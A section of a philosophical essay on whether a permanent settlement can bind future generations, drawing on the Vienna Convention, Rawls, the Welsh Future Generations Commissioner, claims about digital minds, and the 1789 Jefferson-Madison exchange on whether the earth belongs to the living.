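### People bound but not yet born

Even if every voter fully understood a permanent settlement, the voters would be a small fraction of the people it binds. Suppose the first community stays at 100,000 people who live 80 years on average, so about 1,250 are born each year. After 400 years, 500,000 people will have been born under the settlement, five for every person alive on the day of the vote.

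Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a third state without its consent. The Convention gives later generations no similar protection, because the state that signed is legally the same state a century later. In medicine, when a patient cannot decide, someone else decides for her, guided where possible by what she would have wanted. A parent can do this for a child she knows, but someone speaking for people three centuries from now could be confident only of very general interests, such as having water to drink.

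Theories that rely on actual consent do little to justify a settlement to people who never voted on it. A test like Rawls's, whether people could reasonably endorse the terms, is more useful because it applies to them too. For these people, the size of the majority is no evidence of legitimacy, so the settlement has to be justified by its content.

Some places have appointed an official to represent the interests of future generations. A Welsh law of 2015 created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review the decisions of public bodies and make recommendations but cannot overturn them. A community could give such an official more power, perhaps to delay a vote on a settlement until an independent reviewer had examined its long-term terms. The official would still depend on forecasts, though, and might get them from the same kind of AI system that wrote the settlement.

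Bentham's Bulldog argues that nearly all future minds could be digital, and that keeping every decision in human hands would disenfranchise them on an enormous scale. This assumes that digital minds can have experiences that matter, and nobody knows whether they can. If they can, a trade of whole galaxies like the one Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine would decide the lives of vast numbers of beings who have no vote in either of the groups making the trade.

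Refusing the deal also constrains later generations. If the first community votes no, children in both communities inherit a territory where nobody may build. They could negotiate again, unless the settlement was one of Forethought's "early or never" deals, in which case their grandparents' caution would have lost them the opportunity permanently.

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, and that no constitution or law should last more than about nineteen years without renewal. He had calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within that time. Madison replied that later generations benefit from much of what earlier ones do and can fairly inherit the debts that paid for it. He also feared that property rights would collapse at each expiry and that violent struggles would follow.

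A right to reopen the settlement avoids the worst of Madison's objection, since the terms would stay in force until somebody agreed on better ones. In medical ethics, patients can give up many of their rights, but the right to leave a clinical trial may be one that nobody can sign away. It is harder still to see how voters could sign away the same right for their great-grandchildren. Under the Vienna Convention, a state usually cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, so the settlement would have to include one. But the neighbours will give up less water if the next generation can take back the valley's promise.
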